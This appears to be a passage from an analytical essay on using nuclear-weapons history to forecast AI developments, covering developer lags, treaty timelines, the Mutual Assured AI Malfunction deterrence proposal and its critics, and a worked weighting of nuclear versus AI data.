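Four of the eight differences delay a treaty, and the two that clearly affect the pace of spread both make it faster. A forecaster who has to use the nuclear figures can therefore treat the Soviet lag as a high estimate of how long a lead in AI would last, and nuclear negotiating times as a low estimate of how long a treaty with inspections would take to negotiate. The main argument against the second estimate is that fear could make leaders hurry, as Guest assumed.

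### Limited use or false equivalence

Ord recommends reading the history of the bomb as a "detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", rather than as a map. He notes that AI differs in several ways, since the world is not on the brink of total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies may do much of the work. He adds that chance plays such a large part in developing a technology that even a repeat of the bomb project might turn out differently. The history is still worth knowing because it reveals dangers and strategies that people might otherwise miss. On this view, a nuclear base rate is one hint among others, and forecasters can abandon it if they find that AI differs in a relevant way.

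Hatz also defends limited use of the nuclear analogy. Early papers compared AI with the 1940s, when scientists were trying to control a weapon that did not yet exist, and later ones turned to treaties and inspectors. She suggests that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change faster than researchers can study it. Forecasters have the same problem when choosing figures. The seven years from fission to the bomb may have been the right comparison in 2020, and the four-year Soviet lag may be a better one now.

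Others reject the comparison. The political scientist Eoin McNamara (2024) sets out their case in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. According to McNamara, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House see little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence. Such critics think that comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention away from more likely dangers, such as the failure of an AI system that runs national infrastructure. They also worry that governments will respond to AI with familiar tools that do not fit and neglect the new ones it requires.

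People often estimate by starting from a number and adjusting it. Freitas-Groff considers this a reason to use reference classes, because they start forecasters in the right range. But if the reference class is badly wrong, a precise figure such as 49 months may do more harm than no figure, since forecasters may not adjust far enough from it.

The critics are more persuasive about catastrophe than about diplomacy, because American, Chinese and Russian leaders would still negotiate over inspections, allies and who is ahead, whatever AI turns out to be. McNamara himself concludes that the debate has been too selective and that some Cold War ideas, such as reciprocal steps to reduce risk, could help with AI.

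### A strategy built on the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea of nuclear deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents deterrence as one part of the strategy, alongside keeping dangerous AI from spreading and staying competitive.

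Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. In their view, the useful question is how to make those threats stabilising. This position is stronger than a simple analogy with nuclear weapons because it requires only that states fear for their survival and can reach each other's data centres, not that AI resemble a bomb. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the means of sabotage as cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on the chips and power supplies that training requires.

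*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists several critics of the proposal, including Delaney and Peter Wildeford, whose earlier reply was titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threats deter only if the important parties already believe in them, and that there is always someone who hasn't understood them. It also predicts that any such arrangement would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs for a dangerous project. But it accepts that deterrence could give safety research more time, and that an unrestrained race would also risk war.

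The relevant base rate for this proposal is how often states have attacked each other's bomb projects, rather than the record of years without nuclear use that its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack, whereas the proposal relies on threats to attack before a rival finishes building something. Hymans's data cover 17 bomb projects. Foreign forces bombed facilities in three of the countries involved, Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon or was a great power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet project.

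This is evidence against the claim that no superpower would stand by. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a cyberattack is less dangerous than an air raid, and that superintelligence would frighten rivals more than a handful of early bombs did. They may be right, but their prediction then depends on how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

### Weighing the Soviet lag against AI's own

A forecaster who uses evidence from both nuclear weapons and AI has to decide how much weight to give each. For example, the lag between the first developer and the next was 49 months for the bomb, while for Chinese AI models it has averaged seven months (range 4 to 14) since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

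The weight of the Soviet lag depends on two kinds of variation. Suppose single lags typically differ from the average for their own technology by a factor of 1.5, which fits the AI range. Suppose also that the averages for two technologies typically differ by a factor of 5, which is a guess. Measured in logarithms, because lags vary by multiples, the Soviet lag is then worth this fraction of one AI lag:

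(ln 1.5)² / ((ln 1.5)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 0.06

The combined estimate is a weighted average of the logarithms. Since 49 is 7 × 7, it has a simple form. If the Soviet lag has weight w and there are n AI lags of seven months each, the estimate in months is

7 × 7^(w / (w + n))

| AI lags observed | Estimate if the Soviet lag counts as one AI lag | Estimate if it counts as 0.06 of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 months | 49 months |
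| 1 | 18.5 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

With a weight of 0.06, a single AI lag almost determines the estimate. Even a forecaster who treats the Soviet Union as another AI developer gets an estimate below ten months after five AI lags. If technologies typically differ by a factor of only 2, the weight rises to about a quarter, and the estimate after five AI lags is 7.7 months.

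More research on nuclear history would not help much. Even if historians knew the average lag for nuclear weapons exactly, the formula's weight would rise only from 0.060 to 0.063. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between technologies, which studying one technology more closely cannot reduce.

AI lags are not fully independent, because one strong Chinese model can end several of them at once. Ten lags might contain only as much information as two or three. The choice of metric is a bigger problem. SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 447 models, found that the gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. A forecaster would do better to choose the metric carefully than to debate how much weight to give the Soviet Union.

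Applying the AI lags to advanced AI is also an extrapolation, because they were measured on today's models. If the leading developer's models take over most of its research, its lead could grow in a way that the lags since 2023 would not predict. This is a good reason to widen the range around the seven-month estimate, but not to move the estimate toward the nuclear lag of 49 months.

### Where AI has no data

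In the top row of the table, the nuclear figure gets all the weight because there is no other evidence, but it also deserves the least confidence there. On the same assumptions, the Soviet lag alone gives a 95% range for AI's typical lag of about two months to more than a century.

The range for catastrophe is just as unhelpful. The annual probability range for a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is 0.05% to 0.5%, with a midpoint of 0.16% on a logarithmic scale. If the dangers of two technologies typically differ by a factor of 10, the 95% range for a comparable AI catastrophe is about 0.002% to 14% a year, which is wide enough to include both optimistic and pessimistic estimates. The factor of 10 is a guess, but a much smaller one would be hard to defend, because AI differs from nuclear weapons in the ways that matter most for catastrophe: people use it constantly, it acts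 on its own, and it may speed up its own development.

Nuclear figures can be useful even where AI data are missing. No treaty limits the training of AI models, so forecasters have no AI negotiating times to work from, but nuclear negotiating times are still informative because similar governments would be making similar decisions. Nuclear accident rates are a poor guide to how often AI agents misbehave in minor ways, but this hardly matters because companies can count the misbehaviour directly. Nuclear figures are least applicable to AI catastrophe, because AI has no record of its own and the causes are different.

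### How one AI risk estimate weights nuclear war

One of the reference classes Freitas-Groff uses to estimate extinction risk from AI consists of known threats to human survival, from asteroids to bioterrorism. It includes a figure for nuclear war of 5 in 10 million a year, taken from a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The figure covers human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

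The nuclear war figure is one of 16 annual figures in the class. With equal weights, it would supply about 3% of their total. Removing it would raise the average by about 4%, because most of the total comes from a few larger figures, above all bioterrorism. The whole class averages about 0.005% over 50 years, so nuclear war has almost no effect on Freitas-Groff's weighted average across all his classes, which is 3.75%. He gives the most weight to what happened to other species when more intelligent ones appeared.

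Nuclear weapons may affect forecasts more as part of another reference class, inventions that might once have seemed capable of causing extinction. Freitas-Groff applies the Jeffreys prior to this class. In one version, he groups the inventions into ten categories and gets a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next one. If nuclear weapons are one of the ten, removing them would raise the estimate to 5.0%. He suggests treating results from this class as an upper bound, because they leave out everything else people know about human survival.

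By contrast, Guest gave nuclear agreements half the weight in his treaty forecast. Both choices are defensible, because nuclear diplomacy has much more in common with AI diplomacy than nuclear war has with an AI catastrophe. But Freitas-Groff's result depends heavily on his choice of extinction as the event. A forecaster interested in catastrophes that kill at least 10 million people would replace 5 in 10 million with at least 0.05% a year, which is 1,000 times higher. That change would multiply the equally weighted average of the class by almost 30.
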